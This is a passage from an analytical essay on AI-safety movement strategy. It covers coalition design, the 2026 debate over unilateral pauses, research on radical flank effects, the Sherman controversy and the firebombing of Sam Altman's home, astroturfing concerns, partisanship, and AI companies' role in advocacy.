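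The comparison is imperfect because both governments already feared nuclear war and could prevent it only by dealing with each other. A teachers' union or an evangelical church doesn't usually count superintelligence among its main fears at the start, and it can do its own work without MIRI.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration takes the opposite approach by giving every partner something. The two approaches differ most in what is asked of members and what leaders remain free to do.

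| | Single demand (MIRI) | Wide platform (the Declaration) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Anyone who wants to stop superintelligence, whatever they think of other AI | Anyone who broadly accepts all the principles |
| Why a union or church would work for it | Only if its members fear superintelligence | Its own demands are on the list |
| Risk of capture | Low while the demand stays fixed | High, since most of the principles concern other issues |
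| Freedom to bargain | Can give way on anything except superintelligence | Any concession may betray a partner |
| Main way to fail | Supporters agree but do little | Supporters work hard on something else |

The Great American AI Act shows how this difference affects bargaining. A coalition that had promised its members only a ban on superintelligence could have accepted limits on state laws about chatbots without breaking its word. It would still have had trouble with the Act, because audits and published plans don't ban superintelligence. A group with one large demand has to decide whether to accept a small step toward it.

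The single demand also avoids part of Leicht's argument, because it contains no technical threshold that could go out of date and is big enough to rally people. It doesn't solve the third problem he raises, because nobody will be able to see that a ban has prevented an extinction. The demand may also change once officials have to turn it into a rule about particular training runs.

Leicht prefers separate organizations, each speaking for one constituency on its own issue, as Encode does for young people. A group of artists that campaigns on copyright has no focus on extinction to lose, but it can still support an AI-safety bill when its interests happen to match. In *The Flood* he extended this to political money, and asked donors to fund many competing safety organizations so that each political camp hears the case from people it is willing to listen to. He accepted that these organizations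 would sometimes fight each other. He leaves unclear who would make sure that any of them put catastrophic risk first.

### The November dispute over stopping or staying ahead

A coalition cannot stay focused, however it is designed, if its founders disagree about the goal, and in November 2026 they were arguing about the goal. The blogger Scott Alexander had published "Against SURA". SURA is his name for the advice to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he described it, SURA means that AI companies worried about safety must stop whether or not their rivals do, worried employees must resign, and worried countries must restrict AI even if others keep racing.

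Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarizes Alexander's argument before attacking it. Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A after a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July. According to *Introducing Plan A*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the plan depends on a joint system of regulation with China. Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, so people should also prepare for Plan C, in which development continues and the outcome depends on the companies. In Plan C, the companies that care most about safety race to get ahead, stop just before AI becomes too dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe.

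The two plans need different allies. Plan A needs an alarmed public, informed politicians and ways to verify a treaty. Plan C needs people inside AI companies who take the danger seriously, but SURA asks those people to leave. Alexander complains that SURA sacrifices Plan C for the sake of Plan A, and he thinks it makes even Plan A less likely.

If SURA harms both plans, nobody should support it. But if it makes a worldwide pause more likely, as its supporters expect, whether to support it depends largely on how likely Plan C is to work. Suppose, again using made-up numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a worldwide pause, and that humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving if it happened. A campaign for SURA raises the chance of a pause to 15% but makes Plan C one-tenth less likely to succeed.

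| Belief about Plan C | Overall chance of survival without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| It works half the time | 54% | about 52% |
| It works one time in ten | 18% | about 21% |

People should oppose the campaign if they are fairly hopeful about Plan C and support it if they think the plan is nearly hopeless. This disagreement alone can lead them to want opposite things from Anthropic's employees.

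Mowshowitz accepted that Plan A may well fail and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he rejected the assumption that SURA must harm Plan C. He expected reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans, and thought people who resign from leading companies and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Under the example's numbers, a campaign that didn't harm Plan C would be worth running whatever one thought of Plan C. He also noted that he and Alexander differed less in practice than first appeared.

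In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defended, one company stops its research on more capable models, says so publicly, and moves the staff to safety research and products. If nobody follows, it starts again. He also denied that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do. A company that makes such a promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and companies rarely do that. Anthropic's trouble with its own tripwires gives this some support.

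Plan C also assumes that the careful company will have a lead it can use. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026) argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is following such a plan and that its lead is likely to be less than a month. CA23 also acknowledged that Anthropic's commercial success is useful for influencing policy and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

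Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, raised the objection most relevant to coalitions in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He blamed a shift among Bay Area AI intellectuals from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. He argued that under Plan C, a few people decide that they are the good ones and should therefore get the most powerful technology first, and that an openly nationalist entrepreneur would make the same argument with less regret. Buterin would rather people act in ways that would still be good if everyone else did the same. A race fails this test because every competitor can claim to be the responsible one. He described his confidence as only medium.

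His objection explains why Plan C offers outside allies so little. Unions, churches and parents' groups could do little in it except trust a company they don't control. Someone who believes such a company is humanity's best chance may still favor Plan C, and will then have reason to worry about allies who want to shut down every AI company.

The two sides can still campaign together for a treaty, since both would prefer a worldwide pause. They would find it harder to agree on a national data-center moratorium, which is among the demands that outside allies are most likely to make. A moratorium would restrict American companies whether or not China did the same, so it resembles the unilateral restriction that Alexander opposes.

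## How allies affect credibility and party politics

Allies who agree on every demand can still damage each other's reputations. One member's reckless remark may discredit the rest, a shared funder may make real public anger look staged, and an ally loyal to one party may put off legislators from the other.

### The radical flank effect

The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's most extreme members do to its moderates. A group that lobbies and marches may look reasonable beside activists who throw stones, and gain support as a result. Or the public may conclude that everyone in the movement is like the stone-throwers.

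The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970. Waging Nonviolence (2022) presents his findings as evidence that radicals helped the moderates. Historical cases are hard to interpret, though, because activists sometimes turn radical when a moderate rival is already gaining support.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two experiments on a total of 2,772 people. In the second, everyone read about two invented climate groups. The description of the first group varied. It either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars, and it wanted to end fossil-fuel use either over 15 years or within one year. The second group was always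 described as lobbying and demonstrating peacefully.

Average support for the second group was 73.2 when the first used violent tactics and 69.3 when it did not. The gain is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers varied. Violent tactics reduced support for the first group.

The first group's demands made almost no difference to how people saw the moderates. This is relevant to AI because the best-known radical groups there combine drastic demands with peaceful protest. On this evidence, a call to ban superintelligence probably won't do much to make audits look moderate, or to make everyone who wants audits look like a fanatic.

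Other researchers have had mixed results:

- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with 8,001 French people, who learned about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure.
- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments by Nylund and colleagues with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults.
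- Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polls that Ostarek and colleagues analyzed from just before and just after a wave of protests by the British group Just Stop Oil in 2022. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has a stake in the result.
- Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, had an AI model classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They looked at how attitudes to the moderate group Fridays for Future changed when the more disruptive Last Generation was in the news.

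| Study | Effect on the radicals or their cause | Effect on moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | The group lost support, but climate policies did not | Small gain |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | The group and climate policies both lost support, and more extreme protests did more harm | No gain |
| Nylund and colleagues (Anthropocene Magazine) | The group lost support, but the wider movement did not | – |
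| Ostarek and colleagues (Climate Emergency Fund) | – | Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7% |
| Mayrhofer and colleagues | – | Short-term gains in articles and in comments on left-leaning sites, losses in comments on right-leaning sites, no lasting gain |

The British polls had no comparison group, so something else that happened between them could explain the rise. But experiments have a weakness too. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that the studies finding harm mostly used fictional groups that were new to participants, while studies of real groups more often found no harm or some benefit. The studies finding harm include six experiments, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, in which extreme protest made people identify less with causes from animal rights to opposing Donald Trump. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly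 positive effects*, Vandeweerdt had British adults read real news articles about disruptive protests, and the preliminary results were more favorable.

Radicals therefore usually hurt their own group, while moderates gain a little or nothing. The German comments are the most worrying result for a coalition that wants support from both left and right, because the same protests seem to have helped the moderates with one side and hurt them with the other.

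Any benefit also depends on people seeing the moderates as distinct from the radicals. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two are one group. Their experiment made the distinction easy to see, since participants read about two named organizations one after the other.

Leicht doubts that AI-safety groups can meet this condition, because the same funders would probably pay for both the protesters and the policy experts, and few outsiders know the field well enough to tell them apart. He recalls how the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, was an early funder of the field, hurt AI safety. He also thinks that when some groups took a political risk on SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, most of the others shared the damage. These are his impressions, but they fit what the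 experiments suggest would happen when outsiders see the groups as a single bloc.

### John Sherman and the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, an award-winning journalist, as its director of public engagement. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, promised to make AI risk a "kitchen-table conversation". A little over two weeks later, the center parted ways with him after podcast clips surfaced in which he called it a "proper reaction" for people to go to the AI companies' labs and "burn them down". According to Transformer, the center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people who discover that AI companies are risking their lives would reasonably want to shut AI down.

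Some people in the community thought the center had overreacted. In *dirk's quick takes*, dirk read Sherman as predicting what the public would do if it understood the danger, and accused the center of giving in to a pressure campaign. dirk argued that giving in made the campaigners seem to have a point.

The word "proper" suggests approval, though the remark can also be read as a prediction. The center could not expect strangers to give its chief spokesman the benefit of the doubt, and parting with him was the kind of visible separation that might protect a moderate group. A coalition can't dismiss a partner's spokesman, so it can only object in public or end the partnership.

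### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set an outside gate on fire but hurt no one. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. The authorities allege that he threw the bomb, then went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down.

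WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the defendant pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and that he also faces federal charges. His lawyer said that he was having a mental health crisis, that prosecutors had charged him excessively, and that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

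Court filings describe writings in which he warned of "impending extinction" from AI. He had also joined the protest group PauseAI's public server on Discord, an online chat platform. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages there in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI said he had held no role in the group, attended none of its events and received no support from it. The group condemned the attack "unequivocally" and banned him from the server.

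Other organizations also distanced themselves from the violence. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published the same day, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the attack "utterly indefensible". But *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI, faced questions because of the attack. *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

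### Whether organizing channels anger or feeds it

PauseAI argues that frightened people look for something to do, and that a peaceful movement gives them protests, petitions and companions who urge restraint. Without one, it says, isolated and desperate people would act alone. Transformer supports this view by noting that climate activists have warned of disaster for decades, but oil executives have not faced the violence we might expect if such warnings reliably radicalized people.

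The opposing argument is that a movement spreads the belief that a few identifiable executives are about to get everyone killed. Most people who hear this will never hurt anyone, but a larger audience will include more people who might. Transformer acknowledged that a radicalized young man who held this belief might consider arson the lesser evil. Transformer had earlier reported in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence after that incident too.

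The April case doesn't settle the argument. If the allegations are true, two years on a peaceful group's forum did not restrain the suspect. But 34 messages is little involvement, and he could have found warnings about extinction in books and blogs without PauseAI. The climate comparison covers far more people, but climate activists seldom claim that one company could kill everyone within a few years. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare equally frightened people who did and did not join a group, which is hard because violent incidents are rare.

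Both arguments support some of the same precautions, such as moderating forums, reporting threats, and avoiding language that treats executives as targets. These precautions become more important as groups recruit outside their usual circles. Transformer found that people close to AI quickly condemned the attack, while many commenters elsewhere on social media joked about it or cheered.

The attack did no obvious lasting harm to public support for AI rules. Navigator Research found more support for regulation in October 2026 than in December 2025. Support might have risen further without the attack, but a large backlash should have been visible.

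### Why legislators discount organized support

Leicht explains why even a suspicion of astroturfing, the charge Humans First faced, does damage. A legislator who hears from 5,000 people takes them mainly as a sign that many other voters feel the same way, rather than as 5,000 votes to win. Callers recruited by a funder are a weaker sign of wider support.

A flood of calls to a senator's office is weaker evidence of voter anger when a campaign is recruiting the callers. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a senator thinks voters at home are equally likely to be angry about AI or indifferent to it. The chance of a flood of calls is 80% if they are angry and 10% if they are indifferent. When the calls come, the senator should raise the estimated chance that voters are angry from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If a well-funded campaign recruits callers and raises the chances of a flood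 to 90% and 60%, the same calls justify an estimate of only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

Leicht believes that the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly because senators thought the opposition was genuine. If AI-safety funders had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, he thinks, supporters of the ban could have dismissed that opposition as the funders' work. He wrote in 2025 that senior administration officials were already tracking the field's funding and dismissing much of the advice they could trace to its main donors. He worries even more that officials will extend this suspicion to people whom nobody recruited.

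His argument is plausible, but he offers no data on how legislators treat organized calls. Legislators also have evidence that is harder to stage. When about 80% of voters in an Ohio town reject a data center's zoning, the result shows local opposition almost regardless of who paid for the campaign. Paid organizing also isn't deceptive in itself. Unions pay organizers, and legislators know who sent them, whereas astroturfing deceives by hiding its sponsor.

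### Funders as a target, and what disclosure could change

The AI-safety community's links to effective altruism expose it to attacks from both sides. A former Biden administration official, quoted in Politico and cited by Transformer, said Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks "they are the devil". Leicht writes in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that Senator Ted Cruz portrayed the research organization GovAI as a foreign agent. Marc Andreessen called efforts to explain AI risks "propaganda" fueled by "unaccountable dark money", although he is a main backer of the industry's super PAC network.

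AI-safety groups sometimes make the charge easier to believe, as Public First did when it funded election spending in Colorado through a Latino-focused super PAC.

Super PACs have to name their donors, but a nonprofit that gives to one usually doesn't have to name its own. Voters would therefore learn more if groups disclosed their funding earlier and more fully. A group could name its largest funders in its advertisements, and tell legislators how many of their callers it had recruited and how many of its members paid dues. Opponents could still criticize the funding, but they could not claim to have uncovered it.

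Disclosure could protect the credibility of other callers, because officials who know which calls a campaign produced have less reason to discount the rest. It would not make recruited callers more informative. In the example, the senator's estimate stays at 60% even if the campaign is completely open. Disclosure would also give opponents an accurate list of donors to attack, which is probably one reason groups avoid it.

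### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Polls so far show a moderate gap between the parties on regulation (13 points in Navigator's October 2026 survey) but little disagreement that the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. Engagious found that its recommended script about AI's dangers worked with both conservatives and liberals.

These polls don't show whether the gap is growing. To find out, pollsters would have to ask members of both parties the same question over several years. They would also have to ask about danger separately from regulation, since many Republicans who fear AI may distrust the agencies that would regulate it.

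An experiment from late 2024 suggests that political debate about AI need not divide people. Battiston and colleagues found that a pessimistic statement about jobs had more influence on people who started out optimistic, and an optimistic statement had more influence on people who started out pessimistic. Of the participants who signed a real petition, 52% chose the balanced one. But an issue often becomes partisan when well-known leaders take opposite sides and their voters follow them. The experiment could not test this because it attributed the statements to a fictional politician, to keep participants from thinking of a real one.

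Political leaders have begun to take sides on AI, but not strictly along party lines. NDTV Profit reports that dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against the technology industry. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, but Republican voters also hear such warnings from Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis. As long as prominent Republicans disagree about AI, a Republican voter can fear it without feeling disloyal to the party.

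Allies can upset this balance. According to Gage, the populist groups Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry, and nearly all the candidates they opposed were Republicans. Public First wants both parties to take up the issue and ran a separate super PAC to elect Republicans. Yet Transformer's spending tracker labels all three groups "pro-safety". A Republican looking at total pro-safety spending could reasonably conclude that AI-safety money mostly works against Republicans.

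Most of the Republicans Public First supported lost, which adds to the problem. The group now has fewer Republican allies in Congress, and the members with the most reason to be grateful to it are Democrats. Because the losses came in a Democratic wave, they don't show that supporting those Republicans was a mistake.

The main argument for working with both parties is that a law requires 60 Senate votes. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for the industry's network, Leading the Future, made the same point after the election and called for "a broad coalition". He had an interest in saying so, because the 60-vote requirement also gives opponents a chance to weaken a bill. A purely Democratic movement might be more energetic and could still block bad laws, but it would have trouble passing good ones before 2029. Votes on bills in the new Congress will test the strategy of working with both parties better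 than November's races did.

### Separate organizations or a single front

Leicht would address all three problems with many visibly separate organizations. Some would be openly Republican and others openly Democratic. Some would only state what experts agree on, while others would lobby or stage provocative protests. He thinks combining these roles has let opponents portray leading scientists as biased "doomers" who promote one policy. He also wants groups to criticize each other's proposals in public, so that when an ally is in trouble, a group that has often disagreed with it can point to that record.

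He insists that the differences must be real. Another example with made-up numbers shows why this matters. Suppose every organization has a 10% chance of a serious scandal in any year, and one organization's scandal doesn't make another's more likely.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that scandal damages the whole movement |
|---|---|
| One organization | 10% |
| Five organizations that outsiders see as one bloc | 41% |
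| Five organizations that outsiders see as separate | 0.001% |

In the second case, a scandal at any of the five hurts them all, and the chance that at least one has a scandal is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In the third, all five would need a scandal in the same year for all of them to be hurt. Adding organizations therefore protects a movement only if outsiders can tell them apart, and otherwise makes it more vulnerable. A single large organization might have more than a 10% chance of scandal because it employs more people, but real separation is still safer than a single organization, and separation in name only is still riskier.

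Groups that share funders are hard to keep truly separate. Public First and Leading the Future each have one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so each network already addresses the two parties under different names, but anyone who reads the filings can connect them. If one donor pays for five groups that claim to be independent, that may look worse than one openly funded group, because critics can call it astroturfing.

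In *The Flood*, Leicht hopes that new donors will solve this. He expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies go public. These employees disagree about almost everything, from pauses to nationalizing AI companies, so they could fund groups with truly different views. But he admits that a new organization needs experienced staff, tested messages and a reputation in Washington, all of which take time to acquire. The money would still come from the AI industry.

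Supporters of pooling want one super PAC with one strategy that spends all its money where it will have the most effect, and Leicht takes their argument seriously. They believe Democrats will lead on regulating technology, and that no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. A single front can also make a credible threat. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million on the midterms and is known for ending the careers of politicians its donors dislike. Five small groups with different demands could not make such a threat, and a legislator could satisfy whichever group asked for least.

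Leicht replies that extra money soon stops helping. Once a politician has a message that works and a reason to use it, further spending goes into winning elections, where a rival can often cancel its effect by spending much less. Public First lost in New York's 12th District despite its larger budget, which supports his argument. He also reports that heavy spending has led congressional leaders to advise members against taking any position on AI.

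Separate groups work best for persuasion, since a conservative is more likely to listen to a conservative group with conservative donors. Pooling their efforts is more useful in the last weeks before a vote, when legislators need to know exactly which text the movement will accept. The groups could agree on that text and still keep their own donors, staff and messages, much as the opponents of the ban on state AI laws did in 2025. Agreeing on a new law would be harder than agreeing to stop one.

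### AI companies as coalition members

AI companies could bring a coalition more money and technical knowledge than any other partner, but they would make its motives look suspect. Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First's nonprofit arm equals nearly two-thirds of what the network says it spent on the midterms. Company staff also see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders can't.

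The main objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up can't, so strict rules may protect it from competition. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing nonprofit METR, expressed the broader suspicion by analogy, saying that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

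Observers can judge a company's motives partly by how much a rule it supports would burden it compared with its rivals. Anthropic's support for laws that require what it already does is weak evidence of public spirit. Support for letting the government block Anthropic's models would be stronger evidence. Support for limiting the whole industry's pace is harder to interpret, because the limit would restrain Anthropic but might also preserve its lead.

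Some partners would leave rather than make such distinctions. Leicht thinks a left-wing populist might like to campaign on AI risk but would avoid groups tied to AI companies. The Future of Life Institute kept large companies out of its New Orleans meeting, and Humans First asked politicians to refuse money from such companies. Inviting individual employees avoids only part of the problem. Employees can object to what their employer does, and OpenAI's staff helped persuade Greg Brockman to drop a $25 million donation to the industry's network. But many employees own shares whose value depends on the company's growth.

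A coalition can use companies' knowledge without giving them a vote on its demands, for example by asking their engineers to comment on draft rules and publishing the replies. A large donor's influence on those demands is harder to prevent, because a group that depends on one company's money knows which demands might end the funding.
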